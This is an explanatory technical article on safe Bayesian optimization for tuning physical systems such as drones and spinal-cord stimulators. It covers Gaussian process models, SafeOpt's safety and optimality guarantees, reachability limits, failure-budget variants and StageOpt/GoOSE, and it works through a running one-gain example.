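# Safety During Exploration in Safe Bayesian Optimization

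## Background: tuning a physical system by trial

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding good settings of a physical system by running trials on it, where every trial must stay within a safety limit. The system may be a drone, a motor drive or an electrode array over a patient's spinal cord. A setting is a choice of values for the few numbers that an engineer or clinician can adjust. A trial runs the system once at one setting and returns a noisy measurement of how the system behaved.

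### Why the tuning happens on the real system

A controller is the rule by which a machine turns sensor readings into commands. Most controllers contain a few adjustable numbers, often called gains, that set how strongly the machine reacts. Engineers typically compute initial values from a mathematical model, then adjust them by hand on the hardware because the model leaves things out. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) faced a typical case in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Their drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, ran a proprietary on-board controller, and they had no model of its dynamics or time delays. They therefore couldn't calculate the best gains, and to learn how a pair of gains performed, they had to fly the drone with it.

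Therapies pose the same problem. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to choose stimulation patterns for electrode arrays that help patients recover from spinal cord injury. Physicians can choose among many patterns, and they learn the effect of an untried one only by applying it. With prostheses and exoskeletons, the right setting also differs from wearer to wearer, and the tuning session has to be short.

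Even a successful trial takes time and wears out the hardware, so the number of trials matters more than the amount of computing between them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) puts the budget at tens of experiments, whereas deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error) typically needs millions of interactions. Bayesian optimization needs fewer because it tunes a controller structure that engineers already trust, which usually has fewer than ten numbers to adjust.

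Trials are easy to run in a simulator, and engineers often use one to find a first workable setting. But a simulator may be inaccurate, and the hardware is the system that matters. A bad setting in a simulator produces a bad score and the engineer restarts the program, but on hardware the same setting can damage the plant, crash the robot or hurt the patient, and finding a better setting later does not undo the harm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists these three cases as what a safety violation means. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, describe a later drone experiment in which they judged safety by tracking error alone. The search moved towards very aggressive gains, which amplify measurement noise, and a serious crash ended the run.

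### The optimization loop

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the maximum of an unknown function when evaluating the function takes much more time or money than computation. The algorithm fits a statistical model to all the measurements so far, and the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones. The algorithm uses these two numbers to score each setting and picks the one with the highest score. An engineer or automatic test rig then runs a trial at that setting. The algorithm adds the new measurement to the data, refits the model, and repeats the process until the allotted trials run out or further trials seem unlikely to bring enough improvement.

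The formula for the score, known as the acquisition function, has to balance two aims: trying settings that look good and trying settings about which little is known. One of the simplest versions adds the aims together:

next x = the setting that maximizes μₙ(x) + β σₙ(x)

Here μₙ(x) is the model's prediction at setting x after n trials, σₙ(x) is the standard deviation of that prediction, and β is the confidence multiplier, the number of standard deviations to add. A setting can have the highest total because its predicted value is high or because its uncertainty is large. Finding that setting requires no trial, and in the 2021 drone experiments the computation took well under a second per round on an ordinary laptop.

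This rule does not keep the search away from dangerous settings, and it even draws the search towards uncertainty, which is largest far from anything anyone has tried. In the first drone study, the two gains could each range from −0.6 to 0.1, and the drone flew poorly but stably at the starting pair, (−0.4, −0.4). Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with (0.1, 0.1), the corner farthest from the starting pair, where the drone is unstable. Common advice for the ordinary method adds to the risk by spreading the first trials across the whole range. Stenger and colleagues recommend a few more of these trials than there are numbers to tune, except in cases that call for caution.

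### A short history

The idea of choosing trials with a probabilistic model goes back at least to work by Harold Kushner in 1964. Robotics took it up in 2007, when Daniel Lizotte and colleagues tuned the gait of a walking robot. Safety during the search came later. In 2015 Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, the algorithm from which most safe methods descend, and tested it on simulated functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. The first use on a real robot was the drone study, which was posted in September 2015 and presented at a robotics conference in 2016. Across 30 flights, the algorithm tried no setting below the safety threshold. By September 2026 Stenger and colleagues had reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on hardware with Bayesian optimization, 17 of them medical, though they did not claim to have found every such study.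 Of the 110, 57 used the plain loop without extensions and 16 used safe exploration.

### The Gaussian process model

The model in the loop is usually a Gaussian process (GP), as it was in all but one of the 110 hardware studies. A GP treats the unknown function's values at different settings as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Before any trial, the prediction is usually zero and the uncertainty is the same at every setting. Each measurement then shifts the predictions near it and shrinks the uncertainty there.

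Suppose the trials so far took place at settings x₁ to xₙ and returned the measurements y₁ to yₙ, which the vector y collects. The prediction (the posterior mean) and its variance at any setting x are

μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + τ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

The kernel k gives the covariance between the values at two settings. The vector kₙ(x) holds the kernel values between x and each setting already tried, and the matrix Kₙ holds the kernel values among the tried settings. The measurement noise has standard deviation τ, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior standard deviation σₙ(x) is the square root of the second expression.

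The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the kernel determines the weights. The variance starts at k(x, x), its value before any data, and falls as trials accumulate, mostly near the points tried. The measurements y appear only in the first formula, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, a surprising result changes the prediction but not the uncertainty, which depends on where the trials took place.

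The kernel carries the assumption that similar settings behave alike. Safe methods often use one from the Matérn family, which for a single setting x reads

k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r), with r = |x − x′| / ℓ

Here s is the standard deviation of the function's values before any data are collected, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far apart two settings can be and still have similar values. Under this kernel, the correlation between the values at two settings is 0.48 when they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three. A trial therefore gives a lot of information about nearby settings and almost none about settings several length scales away.

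In the first drone study, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the length scale to 0.05 for each gain, on a range 0.7 wide, because they believed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly alter performance. A short length scale is cautious because the model generalizes less from each trial, but it requires more trials.

### What a safe search needs before it starts

A safe search adds a constraint to the loop. The safety function f gives each setting's true safety value, without measurement noise. In the original 2015 formulation, f is also the objective, so one number measures both how good and how safe a setting is. The user chooses the safety threshold h, the lowest value that counts as safe, and f(x) ≥ h must hold at every setting x that the algorithm tries.

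The seed set contains the settings that the user knows to be safe before the search begins. Without it, the algorithm would have no known safe setting to try first. These settings do not have to perform well. In robotics, engineers can often get them from a simulation or from experience with the machine.

Moving beyond the seed set requires some assumption about how f behaves between settings, since a function that could jump anywhere would make every new trial a gamble. One such assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the safety function can change:

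|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

The constant limits the slope, so a setting close to one with a comfortable safety margin cannot be much worse. An engineer can relate it to the machine's sensitivity, which is how much its behaviour changes when someone turns the dial a little.

The other assumption concerns the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, which is the collection of functions that belongs to a given kernel. Its simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different settings,

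f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₘk(x, xₘ)

and the squared RKHS norm of such a function is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. For many common kernels, Fiedler and colleagues describe the norm as a "generalized energy" that penalizes rapid oscillation, so a large or jagged function has a high norm and a small, gently varying one has a low norm. The theory behind SafeOpt assumes that the user knows an upper limit B on this number.

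The length scale, L and B all limit how much the unknown function can vary, but the length scale is part of the model, while L and B are claims about the real system that can be false. The length scale is related to L because the expected steepness of a function modelled by a GP with a Matérn kernel depends on the ratio s/ℓ, so halving the length scale lets the modelled function change about twice as fast.

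### A running example

In a simple example, a machine has one controller gain x, adjustable from 0 to 1. The safety value is also the objective, and the safety threshold is h = 0.5. The Lipschitz constant is L = 2, so the safety values of two gains 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2. The seed set contains one gain, x = 0.30.

The true curve, which the algorithm does not know, rises from 0.85 at the seed to a local peak of 0.95 at x = 0.40. It then falls to 0.5 at x = 0.65, stays below 0.5 until x = 0.75, and rises to 1.0 at x = 1.0. The gains strictly between 0.65 and 0.75 are unsafe, and the best gain, x = 1.0, lies beyond them.

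Suppose the first trial, at the seed, returns exactly 0.85, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the GP starts from a prediction of zero with s = 0.5. The table shows what the GP predicts from this one measurement, as the posterior mean plus or minus one posterior standard deviation, for two length scales of the Matérn kernel.

| Gain x | True safety value | Prediction with ℓ = 0.20 | Prediction with ℓ = 0.05 |
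|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.66 ± 0.31 | 0.12 ± 0.50 |
| 0.70 | below 0.50 | 0.12 ± 0.50 | 0.00 ± 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 ± 0.50 | 0.00 ± 0.50 |

The length scale makes no difference at the seed but a large one at x = 0.40. There, the longer length scale already puts the prediction above the threshold, with a wide margin of error, while the shorter one leaves the prediction almost as uncertain as before the trial. Neither model's predictions yet distinguish the unsafe gain at 0.70 from the excellent one at 1.00.

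## Safe at every trial, or safe only at the end

In the running example, the quickest way to tell the unsafe gain at 0.70 from the excellent one at 1.00 is to run a trial at each. An algorithm may do this if only the gain it finally chooses has to be safe, but not if every trial has to be safe.

### Two problem statements

Constrained Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting that satisfies a constraint, and only the final answer has to satisfy it. Safe Bayesian optimization extends the constraint to every trial along the way. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the trials and x̂ is the setting that the algorithm finally recommends, the requirements are

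constrained: f(x̂) ≥ h

safe: f(x̂) ≥ h, and f(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t

In the first problem, the constraint often makes the answer usable. If an engineer tunes a tracking controller only for low energy use, the best solution is to set every gain to zero, so Stenger and colleagues add a limit on the tracking error. A trial that tracks badly wastes time but need not damage anything. In their example of the second problem, the temperature of a chemical reactor must never cross a critical limit. Among the hardware studies they reviewed, 10 dealt with unknown constraints of the first kind, compared with the 16 that dealt with safe exploration.

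A common score for the constrained problem multiplies two numbers. One is the expected improvement EI(x), the average amount by which the model predicts that x will beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. The other is the probability that x satisfies the constraint:

score(x) = EI(x) · Φ((μₙ(x) − h) / σₙ(x))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the running example, after the seed trial and with the length scale at 0.20, the probability of being safe is 0.70 at gain 0.40, 0.22 at gain 0.70 and 0.16 at gain 1.00. Multiplying by 0.22 lowers the score of the unsafe gain of 0.70 but doesn't rule it out. Once there is little improvement left to find near the seed, a setting with about a one-in-five chance of being safe can have the highest score.

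Some constrained methods also use violations to guide the search. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014), if no setting yet has a high enough probability of satisfying the constraint, the algorithm ignores the objective and tries the setting with the highest probability. If that region is infeasible, the bad results lower the estimated probability there until the search moves elsewhere.

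The table shows one possible run of each kind on the running example, assuming the true curve is straight between the points given earlier.

| Trial | Constrained search: gain | True value | Safe search: gain | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.70 | below 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.67 | below 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.73 | below 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
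| 6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Recommended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The constrained search ends at the best gain in the whole range, with a value twice the threshold, so it has solved its problem perfectly. But three of its seven trials violated the safety constraint. Because the safety value is also the objective here, any search that finds the optimum ends at a safe setting, whether or not its earlier trials were safe.

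Standard performance measures can also hide the difference. Simple regret is the gap between the recommended setting's true value and the best possible value. It is 0 for the constrained run and 0.05 for the safe one. Cumulative regret adds up the gap over all trials, so bad trials increase it, but one catastrophic trial among many good ones can produce the same total as a series of mediocre ones. For problems with safety limits, Stenger and colleagues suggest also counting the violations.

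### The two promises of SafeOpt

The main theorem that Sui and colleagues proved about SafeOpt contains a safety promise and an optimality promise. It assumes that the seed set is safe, that L and B are true limits on the unknown function, that the noise is bounded, and that the confidence multiplier is large enough. Under those conditions, both of the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

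- Safety: f(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t ≥ 1.
- Optimality: f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*.

The user chooses the accuracy ε, and f*_ε is the reachable optimum at that accuracy. The recommended setting x̂ₜ is the one in the current safe set with the highest lower confidence bound, so it is also safe.

The safety guarantee applies from the first trial but does not require the algorithm to make progress. An algorithm that only ever evaluates the seed is certain to satisfy it, and in the running example would always recommend a value of 0.85. The optimality guarantee applies only after t* trials, and on its own would allow any number of safety violations before or after that point.

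Researchers can therefore prove one without the other. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) keep the safety guarantee, but for exploration they prove only that if the safe set eventually stops growing, the uncertainty everywhere inside it shrinks below any chosen level. They leave a convergence result like SafeOpt's to future work. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) states "per-iteration safety" as a separate theorem, and the proof relies on the algorithm sampling only inside its safe set. How the algorithm chooses among the settings in that set affects how fast it learns, but not whether the trials are safe. The main theorem of *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still joins the two clauses.

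The safety guarantee applies to the true value f(xₜ), not the measurement. Stenger and colleagues define the safe problem more strictly, applying the limit to each noisy measurement. In the running example, a gain with a true value of 0.52 satisfies SafeOpt's guarantee, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, about one in three measurements at that gain would fall below the limit of 0.5.

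The optimality promise can take a very long time to come into force. Written with the confidence multiplier β as defined here, t* is the smallest number of trials for which

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + τ⁻²)

N is the number of settings that noise-free safe steps could reach, τ is the noise standard deviation, and γ measures the most information that t* trials can give about the function. Suppose the running example has 60 reachable gains on a grid, with ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.05. The right-hand side is then about 32,600. Even with optimistically low values of β = 2 and γ = 1, t* would exceed 130,000 trials, while a hardware study can run only tens.

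This is a worst-case figure, and the algorithm can find a good setting much sooner. SafeOpt chooses its trials from the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. The user can stop before t* if the confidence interval at each of these settings is no wider than ε, because the recommendation then satisfies the optimality inequality. An engineer whose budget runs out before then, say after 30 trials, has only the safety guarantee.

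### The reachable optimum

The optimality promise refers to the best setting that the search can reach by safe steps, which may be worse than the best safe setting overall. Sui and colleagues define what one step can reach. For a set S of safe settings whose values the algorithm has learned to within ε, the one-step reachability operator is

R_ε(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ h

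The formula starts from the value at a setting x′ in S. It subtracts ε for the remaining measurement uncertainty and L|x − x′| for the most the function could fall between x′ and x. If the result is still at or above the threshold, x must be safe. Applying the operator repeatedly enlarges the set until there are no more settings to add. The resulting set is the closure, written R̄_ε(S₀) for a seed set S₀. The reachable optimum f*_ε is the highest value of f in the closure.

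In the running example with ε = 0, the seed at 0.30 has a margin of 0.35 above the threshold. The function can fall by at most 2 per unit of gain, so the first step certifies gains up to 0.475. The next steps reach about 0.633 and 0.648, and later steps approach 0.65 more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. With ε = 0.05, the expansion stops near 0.62, where the true value is 0.55. Both reachable sets contain the peak at 0.40, so the reachable optimum is 0.95 for both values of ε. The overall optimum of 1.0 lies on the other side of the gap.

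No step of this kind can jump the gap. A safe setting x′ can certify other settings only up to a distance of (f(x′) − h) / L. Suppose an unsafe setting z lies between x′ and the target x. Because f(z) is below h and the function can rise by at most L|x′ − z| between z and x′,

f(x′) < h + L|x′ − z|

The distance that x′ can certify is therefore shorter than the distance to z, and x is farther away than z. For example, the value at gain 0.60 is 0.59, which certifies gains up to 0.645, but the safe gains on the far side begin at 0.75. Certification cannot reach those gains even with more trials or a better sensor.

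The search could reach the far side if the user already knew a safe gain there. From a seed at 0.80, where the true value is 0.60, four steps with ε = 0.05 are enough to certify a gain of 1.00. Other methods jump to separate safe regions using a backup controller that can take over during a trial.

A search over two or more adjustable numbers may be able to go around an unsafe patch, so it is blocked only when an unsafe region cuts the seed off from the optimum. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes a safe region cut off in this way as "topologically separate" from that of the seed. The paper also extends the operator to several safety functions, such as one for temperature and one for force. A new setting counts as reachable only if it passes the test for every function.

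The reachable optimum also depends on how far the seed's value is above the threshold. If the seed were gain 0.63, with a true value of 0.536, subtracting ε = 0.05 would leave 0.486, which is below the threshold. No other setting could be certified from the seed, so the reachable optimum would be the seed itself. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the same risk in mobile networks, where a search that starts from a poor initial set and explores cautiously may never leave the region where it began.

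### The 2015 comparison with an unrestricted search

Sui and colleagues measured how much the safety restriction reduces performance on 100 random functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions. Each function had two inputs between 0 and 1, on a 50 by 50 grid. For each function, they picked 100 random safe points and used each as a separate seed, which gave 10,000 starting situations. The algorithms had 100 trials per run.

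The experiments compared three algorithms. GP-UCB is the unrestricted rule from the background section. Safe-UCB applies the same rule, but only to settings certified as safe. SafeOpt picks the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

Each method's score was the reachable optimum (for ε = 0) minus the best value it had tried so far. GP-UCB reached negative scores because it found settings better than any the safe methods could reach. In the running example, a trial at gain 1.00 would score 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05. SafeOpt did better on average than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck. Settings at the edge of the safe set often have values barely above the threshold, so a rule that picks settings with high values may never try them, and the safe set then stops growing.

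Some of GP-UCB's trials fell below the threshold, while the two restricted algorithms were "very unlikely" to try such settings. Sui and colleagues show the results as histograms and give no violation rates, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The test was also favourable because the functions came from the same kind of model that the algorithms assumed. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that the 2015 experiments used a heuristic for the confidence bounds instead of the theoretical formula. The comparison shows that restricting the trials works well when the model is right, but it doesn't test the theorem under the conditions it assumes.

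The tests on recorded data gave similar results. For the film ratings, a recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated it below the threshold, which was the average of all ratings. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5, the top score. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, from *The Empire Strikes Back* to *Heavy Metal*, all scored above the threshold. GP-UCB started with *Star Wars* and *Men in Black*, but its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the threshold. Across the dataset, GP-UCB made unsafe recommendations considerably sooner than the other two algorithms, which rarely made them.

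### Between the two problems

Many systems can survive a few failures. When a company tunes a drilling machine, some settings may break drill bits, but faster drilling may be worth the broken bits. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr et al., 2020) gives this example and contrasts it with autonomous driving, where a failure can kill people. For cases where failures are tolerable, the paper sets a budget of at most B violations in T trials.

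Their algorithm adjusts its risk to the remaining budget by varying the required probability of safety between 0.01 and 0.99. Each failure raises this probability, by more when few allowed failures remain, and a run of trials without failures gradually lowers it. When it is at or below 0.5, the search may leave the known safe areas, so it can find separate safe areas that SafeOpt would miss. The algorithm also doesn't need a safe seed.

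On a standard six-dimensional test function with B = 10 and T = 100, the algorithm completed 90 safe trials on average. Two ordinary constrained methods completed 68 and 61, because their runs ended when they had used up the budget. The algorithm's average simple regret was 0.09, compared with 0.33 and 0.14 for the other two. The algorithm also found a better controller than the two constrained methods in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, where the budget was 15 failures and each failure means someone has to reset the equipment.

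The algorithm is meant to stay within the failure budget but can exceed it. After the last permitted failure, the required probability of safety becomes 0.99, which still allows a risk of up to 1% per trial. If each of 50 more trials carried a 1% risk and the trials were independent, the chance of at least one further failure would be about 40%. This kind of budget suits failures whose consequences are known and minor enough that an extra one is tolerable.

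Counting failures gives a narrow miss the same weight as a severe one. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) instead sets a budget for the total size of the violations. In its main experiment, each trial uses an amount of the budget equal to the square of its shortfall below the threshold, so a trial at 0.40 in the running example would use four times as much as one at 0.45. Before each trial, the algorithm considers only settings that are very likely to stay within the remaining budget. A budget of zero gives something close to safe optimization, and an infinite budget gives the constrained problem.

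Xu and colleagues tested this on a detailed simulation of a vapor compression system, the kind used in air conditioners. The safety value was the margin by which the refrigerant stayed below 331 kelvin as it left the compressor. With a budget of 10, a single excess of about 3.2 kelvin would have used up the whole budget. An ordinary constrained method exceeded the budget by more than a factor of ten. The budgeted method stayed within it and cut power use by about 9% in 20 steps, improving much faster than safe optimization did. This evidence comes from one simulated machine, but the reasoning also applies to equipment that tolerates brief, slight overheating and suffers lasting damage from a large excess.

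Some losses can be made good by earlier gains. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10% below the revenue that the current version would have earned. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards. If x₀ is the default action and α is the fraction that the company can afford to lose, their constraint is

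f(x₁) + … + f(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · f(x₀) for every t

This constraint must hold at every moment, as in safe optimization, but it limits the running total rather than each trial. Suppose the seed in the running example is the default action, with a known value of 0.85, and α = 0.1. Each trial at the seed earns 0.085 more than the constraint requires. A trial worth 0.45 falls 0.315 short, so four earlier trials at the seed are enough to make up for it. Conservative UCB would wait for nine, because the value of an untried action is unknown and the algorithm allows for it being zero. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for rewards with random noise, dropping the requirement until the final round would not allow a better worst-case guarantee on regret. The approach suits revenue, where one day's profit can cover another's loss, but not a patient or a drone, since no number of good trials makes up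 for an injury or a crash.

Cautious optimization keeps each trial close to earlier ones but sets no limit on failures. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske, 2020) allows a trial at x only if σₙ(x) ≤ c·s, where σₙ(x) is the model's standard deviation at x after n trials, s is its standard deviation before any data, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. At c = 1 the method becomes ordinary Bayesian optimization. The rule needs no safety threshold and works with more than 100 parameters, which makes it useful for improving a robot controller that already works reasonably well and whose failures are mild.

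Small steps lower the risk of a sudden crash, but they don't keep the search out of unsafe regions. With a squared exponential kernel, a length scale of 0.20, c = 0.6 and little noise, a single earlier trial permits new trials up to 0.13 away. With L = 2, the value could fall by as much as 0.27 in one step. From the safe gain at 0.64, the next trial could land at 0.70, inside the gap, or at 0.77, on the far side. A poor result near the edge would lower the prediction beyond it and make the gains there less attractive, but it would not change which gains are permitted, because σₙ(x) does not depend on the measured values.

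## How confidence bounds decide which trials are allowed

Unlike the cautious rule, SafeOpt uses the measured values to decide which settings it may try. It allows a trial at a new setting only if a pessimistic estimate at some certified setting, minus the most the function could fall between the two settings, is at or above the threshold.

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt works on a finite list of settings, such as a grid of gains. In round t, it takes the GP fitted to the previous t − 1 trials and computes a confidence interval for every setting:

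Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − β σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + β σₜ₋₁(x)]

It then keeps only the part of this interval that overlaps with the interval from the round before:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x)

The interval Cₜ(x) has lower bound lowerₜ(x) and upper bound upperₜ(x). Before the first trial, it runs from h to infinity for a seed, because the user has vouched that the seed is safe, and it includes all real numbers for every other setting.

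Because each new confidence interval is intersected with the earlier ones, a lower bound can rise but never fall, so a low measurement cannot remove a setting from the safe set. But if a lower bound is ever too high, it stays too high.

Next, the algorithm updates the safe set:

Sₜ = every x′ for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ has lowerₜ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h

This is the reachability rule from the previous section, except that it uses the lower bound instead of the true value minus ε. The algorithm can compute the lower bound during the search, when the true value is unknown.

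The algorithm then looks for two kinds of useful setting inside the safe set. A possible maximizer is a setting that might be the best one, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. A possible expander is a setting that might enlarge the safe set. To find the expanders, the algorithm supposes that a setting's true value equals its upper bound and checks whether that value would certify at least one new setting:

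upperₜ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside Sₜ

SafeOpt runs the next trial at the possible maximizer or expander with the widest confidence interval. The safe set often stays the same for several rounds while the intervals inside it shrink. When the evidence is strong enough to certify new settings as safe, the set grows, and the new settings may include new expanders and maximizers.

### Two expansions in the running example

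Suppose four trials at the seed, x = 0.30, average 0.85, with β = 2 and a length scale of 0.20. The GP then gives the seed a lower bound of 0.80 and an upper bound of 0.90. The threshold is 0.50 and L = 2, so the lower bound certifies every gain within (0.80 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.15 of the seed as safe. The safe set now runs from 0.15 to 0.45.

At 0.45, the GP's interval runs from about −0.25 to 1.31, so the GP alone would not rule out a very unsafe value there. The algorithm certifies 0.45 because the slope limit guarantees a value of at least 0.50.

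This wide interval also makes a gain of 0.45 a good candidate for the next trial. Its upper bound of 1.31 is above the seed's lower bound, so it is a possible maximizer. It is also a possible expander, because a value of 1.31 would certify gains up to about 0.85. The seed is a possible expander too, because its upper bound of 0.90 would certify gains up to 0.50, but its interval is only 0.10 wide. A gain of 0.15 is as far from the seed as 0.45 and so equally uncertain, and the algorithm could pick either.

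Suppose the algorithm picks 0.45 and the trial returns 0.80. The lower bound there rises to about 0.70, which certifies gains up to 0.45 + (0.70 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.55. The safe set now runs from 0.15 to 0.55. Its widest confidence interval is at 0.15, so the algorithm tries that gain before it continues towards the gap.

Near the gap, measurement noise slows the search further. At 0.60, one trial that returns exactly the true value of 0.59 gives a GP lower bound of about 0.49. This is too low to certify any new points as safe, so the algorithm has to repeat the trial before it can move further.

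### The safety proof

The proof assumes that the bounds are correct for every setting in every round:

lowerₜ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ upperₜ(x) for all x and all t

Intersecting correct intervals gives another correct interval, so this holds whenever every interval Qₜ(x) contains the true value and the seeds are safe.

The rest is an induction over rounds. The settings in S₀ are safe by assumption. Suppose that everything in Sₜ₋₁ is safe, and take any x′ in Sₜ. By the certification rule, some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies lowerₜ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h. Therefore

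f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ lowerₜ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz assumption, the second from the correctness of the lower bound, and the third from the certification rule. So x′ is safe. Since x′ could be any point in Sₜ and the algorithm runs trials only in Sₜ, every trial is safe.

If the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, the whole run is safe with at least that probability. The only difficult part of the safety argument is choosing β so that the bounds are correct with this probability.

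The safety proof does not use expanders, maximizers or interval widths, so an algorithm with correct bounds could choose its trials from the safe set at random and still be safe.

### Changing how the algorithm chooses a trial

Researchers have used this freedom to make the search faster. SafeOpt's rule tends to favour exploration at first, because the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set. It also directly compares the interval widths of the objective and the safety functions, which makes little sense when they have different units, such as a gripping force and a temperature.

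StageOpt (Sui et al., 2018) first expands the safe set, then optimizes within it. In the first stage, it tests only expanders, the settings that could enlarge the safe set, until their confidence intervals are narrow enough or the time set aside for expansion runs out. It then runs an ordinary method such as GP-UCB inside the safe set. StageOpt uses the same rule as SafeOpt to certify settings as safe. In simulations with 30 random combinations of objective and safety functions and ten seeds for each, it enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

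The same paper reports a clinical test with one patient with tetraplegia. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the researchers tuned the pattern of a 32-channel electrode on the spinal cord to improve the patient's grip. The algorithm applied no unsafe pattern, and after around 400 iterations its patterns were better than the physicians' best choice. The test had no comparison with unrestricted search, so we can't tell from it how many unsafe patterns the safe set helped to avoid.

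SafeOpt and StageOpt may spend trials on parts of the safe set's edge that are irrelevant to the optimum. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, avoid this with an add-on called GoOSE. An ordinary optimizer proposes a setting without knowing whether it is safe. GoOSE allows the trial if the setting is in the safe set. Otherwise, it runs trials at certified settings that could help certify the proposed setting or the settings on the way to it.

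GoOSE also builds an optimistic set from upper bounds instead of lower ones. This set contains every setting that the algorithm might still be able to certify, and it determines when GoOSE abandons a proposal. If an optimizer proposed the gain 1.00 in the running example, GoOSE would run trials closer and closer to the gap until the upper bounds near 0.65 were too low to certify anything beyond it. It would then remove 1.00 from the optimizer's options and request another proposal.

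GoOSE's safety theorem holds for any rule that ranks which settings to learn about first. In tests on 40 random one-variable functions and 10 random two-variable functions, Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE with GP-UCB as the optimizer had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt.

Another approach asks how much a trial would tell the algorithm about the safety of other settings. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measure the doubt about a setting z by its entropy,

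H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability, according to the GP, that z is unsafe. The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is one half, and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. After one trial at the seed in the running example, with the length scale at 0.20, the entropy is 0.61 at gain 0.40, 0.53 at 0.70 and 0.44 at 1.00.

For each certified setting x, the algorithm computes the largest expected reduction in entropy that a trial there would cause at any one setting z, and how much the trial would reveal about the best value in the safe set. It runs the trial for which the larger of these two numbers is highest. This rule replaces the explicit search for expanders and works on continuous ranges as well as grids. The 2024 paper also supplies the convergence result that the 2022 version lacked. With high probability, the algorithm eventually certifies the whole reachable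 region, which the paper defines through the GP instead of L, and learns the best value in it to any chosen precision.

The first of the two numbers is necessary. Bottero and colleagues show an example in which a rule that selects trials only for information about the best value in the safe set gets stuck for the same reason as Safe-UCB.

The definition of an expander can also change without affecting safety. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses a purely geometric definition, in which a certified setting is a possible expander if it is the closest certified setting to some uncertified one. In the running example, with a safe set from 0.15 to 0.55, only the two endpoints would qualify.

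### Certifying settings without a Lipschitz constant

Engineers rarely know L. If they set it too low, the algorithm may certify unsafe settings, and if they set it too high, the safe set hardly grows. The most popular version in robotics therefore drops the constant and certifies a setting when its own lower bound is high enough:

Sₜ = S₀ together with every x for which μₜ₋₁(x) − β σₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h

The safety proof is even shorter with this rule. If the bounds are correct, f(x) is at least the lower bound, which is at least h. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the rule on their drones, and the GoOSE experiments used it too. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* still uses it in 2026.

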